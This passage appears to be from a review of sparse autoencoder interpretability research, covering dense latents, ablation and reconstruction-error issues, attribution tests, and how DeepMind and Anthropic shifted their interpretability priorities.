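Some sparse latents are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, though they are supposed to be off most of the time. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these dense latents were artefacts of training. They deleted the directions of the dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned almost no dense latents. When they deleted the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents instead, dense latents still appeared.

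Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some dense latents track the position in a sentence or paragraph. Others affect how certain the model's prediction is, and one near the end of the network mostly promotes tokens that begin with R.

Sun and colleagues make a good case that dense latents serve a function, but some of them don't have a fixed meaning. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with such pairs often moved the text towards the topic they had tracked earlier in that text. The researchers found between 53% and 80% of the results unclear when they judged them against examples from other texts, compared with about 2%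 to 5% when the examples came from the same text.

The choice of ablation also matters more for dense latents. A latent that is active on half of all tokens may have an average activation far from zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation could give it very different scores. HalluSAE's latents had a median activation frequency of 58%, which may help explain why they had such large effects on the logits but did not correct wrong answers.

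### The activation that latents leave out

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct also limits what its latents can explain, as Marks and colleagues found when they removed error terms from their circuits. More training data hardly helped in one of Ghosh and colleagues' comparisons, where an increase from 5 million to 500 million tokens raised the loss recovered from 0.993 to 0.995. A score of 1 means that the model predicts text as well with the reconstruction as with the original activation, and 0 means that it does no better than with the activation set to zero. If zeroing the activation raised the model's loss by 10, using a reconstruction that scored 0.995 would still raise it by 0.05. This SAE had about 1,300 latents active on each token, so even a very long list of latents did not fully explain the activation.

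Tests of attribution scores differ in how they treat the error term, the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. Guo and colleagues kept the error term and changed only the latent's contribution. Xie and Al-Moubayed, like Hoang and colleagues, compared a reconstruction with the latent to one without it. This also isolates the latent's effect, but in a model slightly altered by leaving out the error term. Neither approach measures what the error term does, although Li's test of the margin graph showed that it can strongly affect the output.

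### How laboratories responded

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. Linear probes did better, and the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could also match SAEs at finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data. This result is a stronger challenge because the main advantage of SAEs is supposed to be finding problems nobody has labelled. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described how the DeepMind team turned towards safety problems in current models and used measurable tasks to check progress.

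These results concern the usefulness of SAEs, not the accuracy of attribution, which also works on neurons and attention heads. Anthropic continued to publish on SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 included work on SAEs for activations averaged over a whole conversation turn. In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's team would put less emphasis on explaining networks completely and more on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult, while methods that translate a model's internal activity into text were making progress. Anthropic already uses such methods in monitoring deployed models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
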